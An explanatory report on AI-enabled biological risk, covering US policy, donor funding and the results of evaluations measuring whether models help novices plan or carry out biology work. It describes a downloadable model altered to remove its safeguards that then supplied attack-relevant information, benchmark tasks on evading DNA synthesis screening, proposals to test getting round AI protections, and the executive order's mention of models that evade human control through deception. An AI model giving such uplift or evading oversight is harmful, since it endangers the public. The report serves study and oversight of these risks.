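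In October, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), which discussed safeguards and new forms of oversight for AI tools that help engineer living things. The launch took place in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. NTI's press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, stressed the benefits to science and urged governments, companies and scientists to act quickly.

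The report came from a small circle. Its lead writers included Nicole Wheeler, who had commented on Sandbrink's draft, and Jaime Yassif, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's earlier grant to NTI would have run out by late 2022, so it isn't evidence of who paid for the report. Open Philanthropy's influence is easier to see in who worked at NTI than in the choice of this project.

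Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands or out of control. Examples in the definition were models that make it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that enable powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. The order thus put biological misuse and AI takeover in the same legal category, much as Amodei had proposed for testing.

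Companies training such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The duty generally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, so that the duty could cover design tools as well as chatbots. The order also commissioned a study of how AI could increase biological risks, and it tied federal research money to the use of screened DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

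Officials and companies had agreed to focus on biology before the order. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including security testing for major risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". Donors were therefore at most one of several influences at the federal level.

Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of Open Philanthropy's oldest grantees, testified to a Senate health subcommittee on 8 November. He called for a rapid assessment of whether the order would deal with "high-end biological risks" or whether Congress needed to act. He also wanted developers to be required to test risky models, with a government agency checking the results.

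### What Politico reported

Brendan Bordelon wrote two articles in Politico, a Washington news outlet, about the influence of Open Philanthropy's money. The first, in October 2023, was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit about a year old. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

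According to Fortune's (2023) summary, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in such posts. The funding and placements are a matter of record, but the article also linked the fellows to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules constraining technology companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that Open Philanthropy favoured licences for AI developers because only a few large companies close to it could meet the conditions.

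Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay fellows directly. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing them. His reply appears in The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to the programme.

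By Levine's account, the fellowship began as work for Open Philanthropy, so the donor almost certainly took the lead here. But the fellowship's purpose was to place technical people in government, and biological misuse was only one of the subjects they might handle. Their posts gave them access to lawmakers, but a list of placements can't show what they advised or whether they changed any policy on AI and biology.

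The second article appeared in mid-December, six weeks after Biden signed the order. Politico reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and some of his colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which set the rules on dual-use models. Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND was helping with the order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited both facts in a hostile letter to Matheny demanding details of RAND's role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to the Senate in September 2023.

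There is good evidence that RAND helped draft the order, but it is less clear how much of the final text it supplied. The order's match with the September testimony is weak evidence by itself, because others had made the same recommendations. Amodei had asked for testing of new models, and Dybul and Sandbrink had both asked for compulsory DNA screening. Helena also says that its statement influenced US executive orders on AI.

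RAND tried to narrow the claim. According to Cruz's paraphrase, a spokesperson said RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order. That and his earlier statement could both be true if his staff did the work, but they give rather different impressions.

Nevo gave the most specific reply on biology. He told VentureBeat that neither he nor the Meselson Center had directly taken part in the order or known about it beforehand, although their work might have indirectly influenced some of its provisions. He added that the rules on protecting model weights repeated commitments companies had made months earlier. He objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone", since advising policymakers is RAND's job. He was also not surprised that so many people in the field had links to effective altruism, because until recently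 that community had been among the few groups working on AI safety.

Critics on the left and right made almost opposite complaints about how the donors' agenda was affecting policy. VentureBeat reported that, according to critics of effective altruism, bias, misinformation, high-risk uses of AI and ordinary cybersecurity were losing attention. Cruz thought the administration was paying far too much attention to misinformation and that the order would help it censor speech. The order also had sections on civil rights, privacy and workers, so the biological provisions didn't push those subjects out of the text. The provisions may still have taken time and political effort that officials or Congress would have spent elsewhere, but that is harder to measure.

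### Did donors ask for the work first?

In 2023, companies and researchers published most of the work on the overlap between AI and biology. This suggests Open Philanthropy followed their lead, but publication dates don't reliably show who had the idea first. A programme officer can discuss projects with a grantee in private, as Open Philanthropy had planned to do at Johns Hopkins. A grantee who knows a funder's interests may also not need to be told what to work on.

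A donor can also shape a field without making requests. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) looked at Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny recruited to the White House from the Georgetown centre. The university kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper accepted that his ties to the centre didn't prove its donors had dictated his views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Their money still gives those people a larger place in the debate.

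*Propaganda or Science*, an online critique, made this complaint more harshly about a paper in which the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The critic checked every citation about biological risk, including Sandbrink's paper, Helena's statement, Anthropic's post and Amodei's testimony. In the critic's view, most of the evidence rested on a single classroom exercise, in which students used chatbots for an hour to look up dangerous pathogens and nobody checked what they could have found without AI. Anthropic's claims were better evidence, but outsiders couldn't see the data.

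According to the critique, Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the bad papers, and such research was "always going to give the same result". The second claim doesn't fit Sandbrink well, because he pointed out that the exercise had no comparison group and left open whether chatbots taught people more than a search engine could. The paper on open release still cited him in support of its warning that AI could help non-experts obtain biological weapons, and a reader who didn't look up his work could easily have missed his doubts.

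## How much money goes to AI and biology?

Work on biological misuse does not get the largest share of AI safety donors' money. Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, and only a small part of the biosecurity money had a stated connection with AI. Donors may still favour biology over other kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, but there is less public evidence for that.

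### Biosecurity and AI safety budgets

In 2026, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity page listed over $260 million across more than 140 grants since 2015, including work on natural outbreaks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from August 2026 or later, gives recent commitments by year.

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Ratio |
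|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the full year | Over $150 million so far | Not comparable yet |

"Fieldbuilding" means recruiting and training people. The biosecurity column totals at least $245 million over less than three years. The six large grants from before 2023 add about $46 million, so the true total is probably above $290 million and the figure on the fund's page out of date.

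Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets have both exceeded its own forecasts. In its spring *Request for Proposals*, the biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. Chief executive Alexander Berger warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. But in August alone the organisation committed $352 million to AI, about as much as in all of 2025.

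Biosecurity received about 15% of the combined AI safety and biosecurity budget in 2024 and 16% in 2025, so the two areas' funding grew at about the same rate. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, leads both areas, according to her staff profile. She could presumably move money towards biology if she thought it deserved more. But Coefficient Giving reports that the main limit on its work is staff time. A small team can spend only so much, however important its subject, so the split is weaker evidence of her priorities than it looks.

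The growth has a lot to do with AI. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donors and wants its fields to be ready for them. The biosecurity call also cites rapid progress in AI and biotechnology, and lists viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria among the biggest risks to humanity. A grant for respirators may therefore exist because of worries about AI, even though its description doesn't mention AI.

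### Which grants concern AI and biology?

The table lists grants of publicly known size made since 2023 to organisations that work on AI and biology. Most of these organisations also do other work.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Programme that paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | Over $15 million | 2023 | Risks from advanced AI | AI |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $16.5 million | 2023 or later | Biosecurity | Presumably biosecurity |
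| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $6 million | After July 2024 | Spent at its president's discretion, on technology and security policy | AI |
| Open Philanthropy | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5,119,246 | About 2024 | General support | Biosecurity |
| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $4 million over three years | 2024 or 2025 | General support | Biosecurity |
| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $37,000 | March 2025 | Measuring how a group of experts does on a virology test for AI | AI |
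| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $18,550 | March 2025 | Online dashboard of AI models' results on biology tests | AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio | $17.2 million | 2026 | Early detection of outbreaks | Presumably AI Resilience |

The approximate dates are inferences from the order of grants in Open Philanthropy's database, where some titles include a year.

Other funders are harder to put in a table. OpenAI, the company, gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) a grant for an international system to share information about biosecurity threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*. It chose NTI and 13 other organisations from more than 400 applicants. The $1,076,000 grant that Sentinel Bio advised on went to the Johns Hopkins centre, which works on AI among many other things. Any biology grants from the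 Survival and Flourishing Fund would be scattered through its general round, but the fund is too small to change the overall picture. Even if it gave biology $40 million, the top of its expected range for 2026, that would be about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving has already committed to biosecurity this year.

### The problem of classification

The $37,000 grant to SecureBio shows why the totals are hard to determine. SecureBio had made a benchmark, or standard set of questions, called the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how much AI models know about practical virology. According to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), the grant paid for a study of how well groups of experts do on the test. A group sets a tougher standard than a virologist working alone, which helps people judge what a model's score means.

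SecureBio's $37,000 grant for improving AI benchmarks was for work on biology, but it came from the programme on risks from advanced AI. So did the $18,550 for its dashboard, which Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) describes as a way to make the testing of language models in biology more transparent. A total of only the biosecurity programme's grants would miss both. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists the $37,000 grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks", the division that contains both programmes, and identifies the programme only in the notes.

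Moving $37,000 from one column to another hardly matters, since it is about 0.01% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. General support matters far more. Since 2023 the SecureBio grants with public amounts from Open Philanthropy have come to $8,055,550:

- $4,000,000 for early detection of outbreaks, made up of $3,430,000 for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material, and $570,000 for an early-warning project
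- $4,000,000 for general support, which SecureBio can spend as it likes
- $55,550 for the two AI evaluation projects

By stated purpose, 0.7% of this money went to AI. But SecureBio has two divisions, one for detection and one for AI, and it could have spent some or all of its general support on the AI division. AI's share would be about 26% if SecureBio split that support evenly between the two, and just over half if the AI division got all of it. The grant records don't show which of these figures is closest to the actual share.

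Grants to advocacy groups are also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy gave Global Shield $2,320,000 for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The database lists the grant under biosecurity but labels it as AI risks, and its title could fit either category.

### A narrow count and a broad count

The same uncertainty affects the biosecurity programme as a whole. One run of entries in Open Philanthropy's database, from roughly 2023 to 2025, contains 24 grants labelled biosecurity, worth $32,091,258 in total. None of their titles mentions AI. Adding the two SecureBio evaluation grants from the AI programme brings the total to 26 grants worth about $32.1 million.

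The narrow count includes only grants whose stated purpose is AI and biology. The broad count adds general support for SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The broad count would be larger if it included the $16.5 million that RAND received for biosecurity, which isn't in this run of the database.

| Count | AI-bio money | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity programme's grants only, judged by title | $0 | $32.1 million | 0% |
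| Narrow: stated purpose, whichever programme paid | $55,550 | $32.1 million | 0.2% |
| Broad: adds general support for SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $9.2 million | $32.1 million | 29% |
| Broad, with RAND's biosecurity money | $25.7 million | $48.6 million | 53% |

A fair estimate must lie between 0.2% and 53%. The narrow count is too low because an organisation with unrestricted money can work on AI without a grant that mentions it. The broad count is too high because it treats all the money for SecureBio's detection work, British policy advice and RAND's disease surveillance as funding for work on AI. Adding a single RAND gift raises the share from 29% to 53%, so a few large grants missing from this list could change it substantially in either direction. The 24 grants account for at most a third of the $95 million that Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in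 2024 and 2025.

Dollar totals also understate the importance of low-cost work. A question-and-answer test of AI models can cost tens of thousands of dollars and still affect how several companies judge their products, while the cost of a respirator stockpile grows with the number of people it protects. The two evaluation grants are 8% of the 26 grants but only about 0.2% of the money.

### What the rest of the biosecurity money buys

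Detection, air cleaning and protective equipment received about $5.7 million, or 18%, of the money in the 24 Coefficient Giving grants. People sometimes describe these areas as the main part of its biosecurity work, which fits its plans better than these grants. Drug development received another $3.7 million, including $2.3 million for the drug company Exscientia. Apart from grants to SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the remaining $13.5 million went mostly to policy groups, fellowships and academic centres. The largest recipient was the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, which received $6.5 million for fellowships, policy work and running costs. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, one of Open Philanthropy's first biosecurity grantees, received $4.6 million.

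The current strategy relies more on physical defenses. Coefficient Giving lists four "pillars" of Snyder-Beattie's plan against engineered catastrophes: personal protective equipment, buildings hardened against pathogens, detection that works for any pathogen, and medical countermeasures that can be made quickly. All four would work the same way whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot.

The 2026 call for proposals gave AI a clearer place, mainly in one of its four categories, technical safeguards and governance. The other three were stopping transmission, policy, and bringing people into the field. Coefficient Giving's priorities for technical safeguards were evaluations rigorous enough that a bad result would "unambiguously prompt action", and safeguards that detect or deter misuse, along with attempts to break them. It suggested an organisation that would regularly test whether a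 well-resourced group could get around AI companies' protections, and studies of how fast freely downloadable models are catching up on dangerous biological skills. Work on detection and medical countermeasures, two of the four pillars, was outside the call's core priorities and had a lower chance of funding.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published how this year's $150 million divides among these categories. Its older grants may be a poor guide, because most of its catastrophic-risks division's grants over $20 million date from 2026. A few large purchases of respirators, or one large evaluation programme, would change the proportions substantially.

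### Takeover, cyberattacks and persuasion

Research on keeping AI systems under human control receives much more money than biosecurity, and the gap has widened. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. That was about one and a half times the biosecurity budget in 2024 and about two and a half times in 2025.

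This year's biggest grants are even larger. The organisation approved $160 million for Resolution, a new group led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, to work on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, or methods for safely getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to deceive their users. Together these come to about $230 million, while the biosecurity team had committed "more than $150 million" to everything it funds.

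Some AI safety money goes to work that isn't specific to AI takeover. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, is as relevant to misuse or jobs as to rogue systems. The RAND money could also serve several purposes. But alignment and control alone received more in two grants this year than all of biosecurity.

There is less evidence on how donors divide their money among types of misuse. The clearest is in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. The fund chose its projects from over 100 proposals, and at least three are about cyberattacks. Morgan State University is comparing people's performance in cybersecurity operations with and without AI, Nemesys Insights is running an uplift study and building a benchmark for industrial control systems, and the University of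 Illinois is evaluating AI agents that can operate computers. SecureBio received support to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. Cyber projects outnumber biological ones in this small group, the reverse of what a strong preference for biology would produce. But the fund's donors included AI companies, which have commercial reasons to care about hacking, as well as philanthropists such as Tallinn, so its choices are weak evidence about longtermists in particular.

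Funding for work on persuasion, the use of AI to manipulate people on a large scale, barely appears in the records. Coefficient Giving's yearly figures have no line for it, and the OpenAI Foundation has not made it one of the main areas of its resilience programme. Coefficient Giving has a dedicated biosecurity team but, judging by its list of focus areas, no equivalent for cyberattacks or persuasion. This is the strongest sign in the records that its donors favour biology among misuse risks. But the team dates from before they worried about AI misuse, so it doesn't prove that they later compared the three risks and chose biology.

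"Most readily" could also refer to speed. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute drawing mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing it with him. Applicants to the biosecurity call submitted at most 500 words by 11 May, waited until about the end of June for a reply, and then went through a full investigation of one to two months. The comparison is unfair because the Tsimerman grant is a showcase example and the biosecurity call is a standard open call, but it gives no reason to think that biosecurity grants are approved faster.

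### The OpenAI Foundation's commitments

The OpenAI Foundation could soon outspend all the other donors. Its $25 billion pledge has no deadline, but Taylor expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion within a year across life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. Its announcements in 2026 include:

- April: $100 million for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease
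- June: more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, which it was still finalising
- September: more than $125 million for scientific datasets, according to Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*
- October: $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)

These add up to about $405 million. More than half, $225 million, is for medicine and drug discovery. That money has no declared connection to biological weapons, although some of the datasets could presumably help people develop vaccines or treatments.

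The money for biosecurity comes from the $130 million for resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, divided it into four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and young people. He did not say how much each area would get. Biology and model safety were on the foundation's first published list in the spring, and cybersecurity had been added by June. Zaremba's plans for biology resemble Coefficient Giving's and include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, early detection, and efforts to make it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials.

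The only biosecurity grant with a public amount is the $17.2 million for SecureBio's detection division. If it is part of the $130 million, biology has at least 13% of the resilience money and about 4% of everything on the list above. Nothing published suggests that the foundation split the $130 million evenly among the four areas, which would give biology about $32 million.

The SecureBio grant is also hard to classify. It comes from a foundation worried about AI, and SecureBio justifies the work partly by AI's progress. The group argues that models' abilities in biology and hacking tend to grow together, and that the world will need defences that don't rely on any one company's safeguards. But the grant pays for finding new pathogens wherever they come from. The narrow count would leave it out, while a generous count would include all of it.

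The grant also creates an awkward relationship. It funds only SecureBio's detection work, but SecureBio's other division tests OpenAI's models before their release. SecureBio said that the money would not influence what it says about any company's models, including OpenAI's, and that the foundation fully agreed. Even so, the foundation's wealth depends on its stake in OpenAI, so SecureBio now depends partly on the success of products whose dangers it reports on.

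### What the records leave out

Grant databases leave out companies' own spending. OpenAI led a $15 million investment round in Red Queen Bio, a start-up building defences against AI-enabled biological weapons, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). A month earlier, OpenAI had backed Valthos, a biosecurity software company in New York. OpenAI may profit from these investments, but they support the same kind of work as some grants. Donors' records also leave out what Anthropic spent on 150 hours of expert testing in 2023.

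Most private donations aren't publicly visible either. In January 2024 Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give their money away, was recommending SecureBio to its members, according to *Call notes with SecureBio* by SoGive, a British group that advises major donors. Members who followed the recommendation could have given directly, without a published grant. Clients of Longview Philanthropy and the donor whom Sentinel Bio advised could have done the same. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, but its annual letter doesn't divide that sum by cause.

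Some large commitments have no itemised list yet. In October 2026 the latest news on resilience on the OpenAI Foundation's home page was still Zaremba's June essay. Caution about information hazards may also keep some of the grants most relevant to AI and biology out of the records. Counting company investments would also raise the AI-bio share, because the start-ups exist largely to deal with AI, while any large unpublished purchases of protective equipment would lower it.

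## What have the AI-bio evaluations found?

AI models help novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer but, on the evidence so far, much less in a laboratory. This evidence comes from about a dozen studies since 2023, several of them by organisations that AI safety donors fund, above all SecureBio. The evaluations can measure what a model knows, what a person can plan with its help, or what a person can physically do with its help. There are many computer-based tests because they are cheap and quick, but very few laboratory trials, which take months.

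### Two early exercises

Kevin Esvelt of SecureBio was behind the two exercises that started the debate over AI and biological weapons. In the first, in 2023, a class of non-scientists questioned chatbots about pandemics. Chan and colleagues report that within an hour the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them.

In the second, later that year, volunteers posing as attackers questioned two copies of a freely downloadable language model, one with its usual safeguards and one that the organisers had altered to remove them. The ordinary copy mostly refused to help, but the altered copy gave some volunteers most of the information they wanted.

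The second exercise showed that the safeguards on a downloadable model do little to stop someone willing to remove them. But neither exercise had a group that used only the internet, so neither measured uplift, and people might have found the chatbots' answers with a few searches.

### The charge that donors paid for advocacy

The missing comparison was central to *Propaganda or Science*, the 2023 critique by a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn. The writer accused Open Philanthropy of paying for advocacy in the form of research, and proposed two tests for any claim that openly released models would help bioterrorists:

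- Can people get the same information elsewhere, for example from a search engine or a textbook?
- Is information what stops them?

The claim that information from AI helps attackers is weak if that information is easy to find elsewhere or if attackers mostly lack something else. An evaluation needs a control group to settle whether the information is easy to find, and laboratory work to settle whether attackers mostly lack something else.

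The researchers who ran the exercises conceded that they had no control group. They said their conclusion was about future models, which would be more knowledgeable than those of 2023. This is a good reason to start testing early, but it does little to strengthen the exercises as evidence, because a forecast about future models hardly depends on the answers a 2023 model gave a class of students.

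Another reply was that the most persuasive evidence is too hazardous to publish, which is the reason Anthropic gave for keeping its 2023 findings private. This is a fair explanation for why so little evidence was public, but it doesn't explain the lack of a control group. Researchers can publish the average scores of two groups without publishing anyone's answers, as later trials did.

The remaining replies addressed the funding and argued that grantees choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. RAND, for example, says in its funding statement that clients, donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. Institutions routinely make such statements, so this one proves little by itself. The work that funded researchers went on to publish is more informative, and RAND soon provided an example.

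### RAND and OpenAI add a control group

RAND researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, give the p-value as 0.64. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

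One of Open Philanthropy's major grantees reported that AI made no measurable difference, but the result has limits. Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect, the models dated from the summer of 2023, and the teams used public versions that refused some of their requests.

In early 2024, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Graders scored their answers on tasks related to creating a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift.

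OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding a small effect, just as a biosecurity group might have an interest in finding a large one. Still, RAND and OpenAI reached similar results despite their different incentives. By early 2024, the provisional answer to the critic's first question was that people with internet access alone did about as well as people who also had the models of the time. Experts gained more than beginners, an early hint that trained people might get more out of a chatbot, but the numbers were too small to establish this.

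### Tests on a computer since 2025

SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions describe experiments that have gone wrong and ask what the researcher should do. SecureBio reported that the best model answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own areas of expertise.

Those percentages look low because an answer counts only if the person or model picks every correct statement, and no incorrect ones, from a list of 4 to 10. Someone guessing at random would have between a 1 in 16 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting a question right, depending on the length of the list. The test therefore separates knowledge from guesswork quite well, but it doesn't measure whether a beginner would know to ask the question.

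*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The researchers were from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could use several leading models at once.

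Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. That is a large effect, but smaller than the headline result that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate". The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) in the two groups. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

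Some details make the result less dramatic. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Most people answering the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for doing well. Zhang and colleagues note that this gave them little incentive to cheat, but it also gave the internet-only group little incentive to persist with a hard question. On many tests the models did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices often lowered the models' scores.

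The most interesting exception was a long virology design task. Everyone received the published paper that the task was based on, and the AI group did no better than the internet group (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because participants with the paper mostly had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, much of the help AI gives beginners is in finding and assembling published knowledge, so someone who already has the right document needs it less. However, the evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and the models refused some requests.

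Other evaluations test AI agents, models that use software tools and work through many steps, without a person working alongside them. SecureBio and Active Site, a research group that also runs laboratory trials, built *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) to test whether agents could write code for a laboratory robot, design pieces of DNA for assembly, and get a sequence past DNA synthesis screening. Eight models each tried every task ten times, and all of them beat the median human expert on all three tasks.

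The experts were biologists who could also program, and their average scores were low, between 20% and 33%. Some of their errors were coding mistakes, so the tasks test programming as well as biology. The experts spent 175 hours on roughly 35 attempts. That is about five hours each, which was the time limit, so more time might have helped them. The agents did best where published work already gave good instructions and worst on the screening task, which had no published method to follow. Several of the newest models refused to do the screening task.

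Liu and colleagues also checked one result in the real world. A person loaded an OpenAI model's scripts into a robot and reported any error messages back to the model. The robot then assembled the intended DNA in all three experiments. This was a small success with a routine, harmless procedure, but it suggests that a robot could help make up for a beginner's lack of manual skill.

Amazon's study is the main recent one that found no clear uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Participants in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group had AI from the start, another planned without it and then revised its plans with it the next day, and a third never had it. This let Amazon measure how much AI helped people write a plan separately from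 how much it helped them improve one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Some AI-assisted instructions were rated as good as an expert teacher's, yet Gupta and colleagues could confirm a material uplift only for radiological attacks. So a model can give excellent explanations without helping its users write better biological plans than people with a search engine. Amazon was testing its own product before release, so there is reason for some caution about the reassuring result.

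### Trials at the laboratory bench

The first careful attempt to measure whether AI helps people carry out biological work in a laboratory, rather than just plan it, was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory. It is one of the few studies with no visible link to AI safety donors. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless but fiddly task, making bacteria produce a human protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

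On the first try, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The totals after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports one more success in the control group, which would make two of five, but gives the total as three of five. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

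The staff's observations are the more useful part of the study. In preliminary sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model avoided this, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on how AI helps or fails, since they will rarely be large enough for statistical tests.

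Active Site tried to run a large enough study, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It enrolled 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience. Between June and August 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the work itself, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

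An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The models ran without the safety filters that companies put on their public products. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI, and the team registered its plans in advance. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but neither had authority over it.

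Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI seemed to help with growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how the trial had gone, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI completed the step than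 of people without it. The exception was the final step of joining pieces of DNA together.

The trial's null result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, but it does make a very large one unlikely for beginners with these models. Before the trial began, the team expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Experts and forecasters in a companion study guessed 12% and 27%. Actual success rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked even a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

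The trial also left out some of the problems an attacker would face. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND researchers published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and concentrated on the DNA task. In the first step, which can be done entirely on a computer, people have to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right method for joining them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. The table divides the AI group by what they used in their last attempt.

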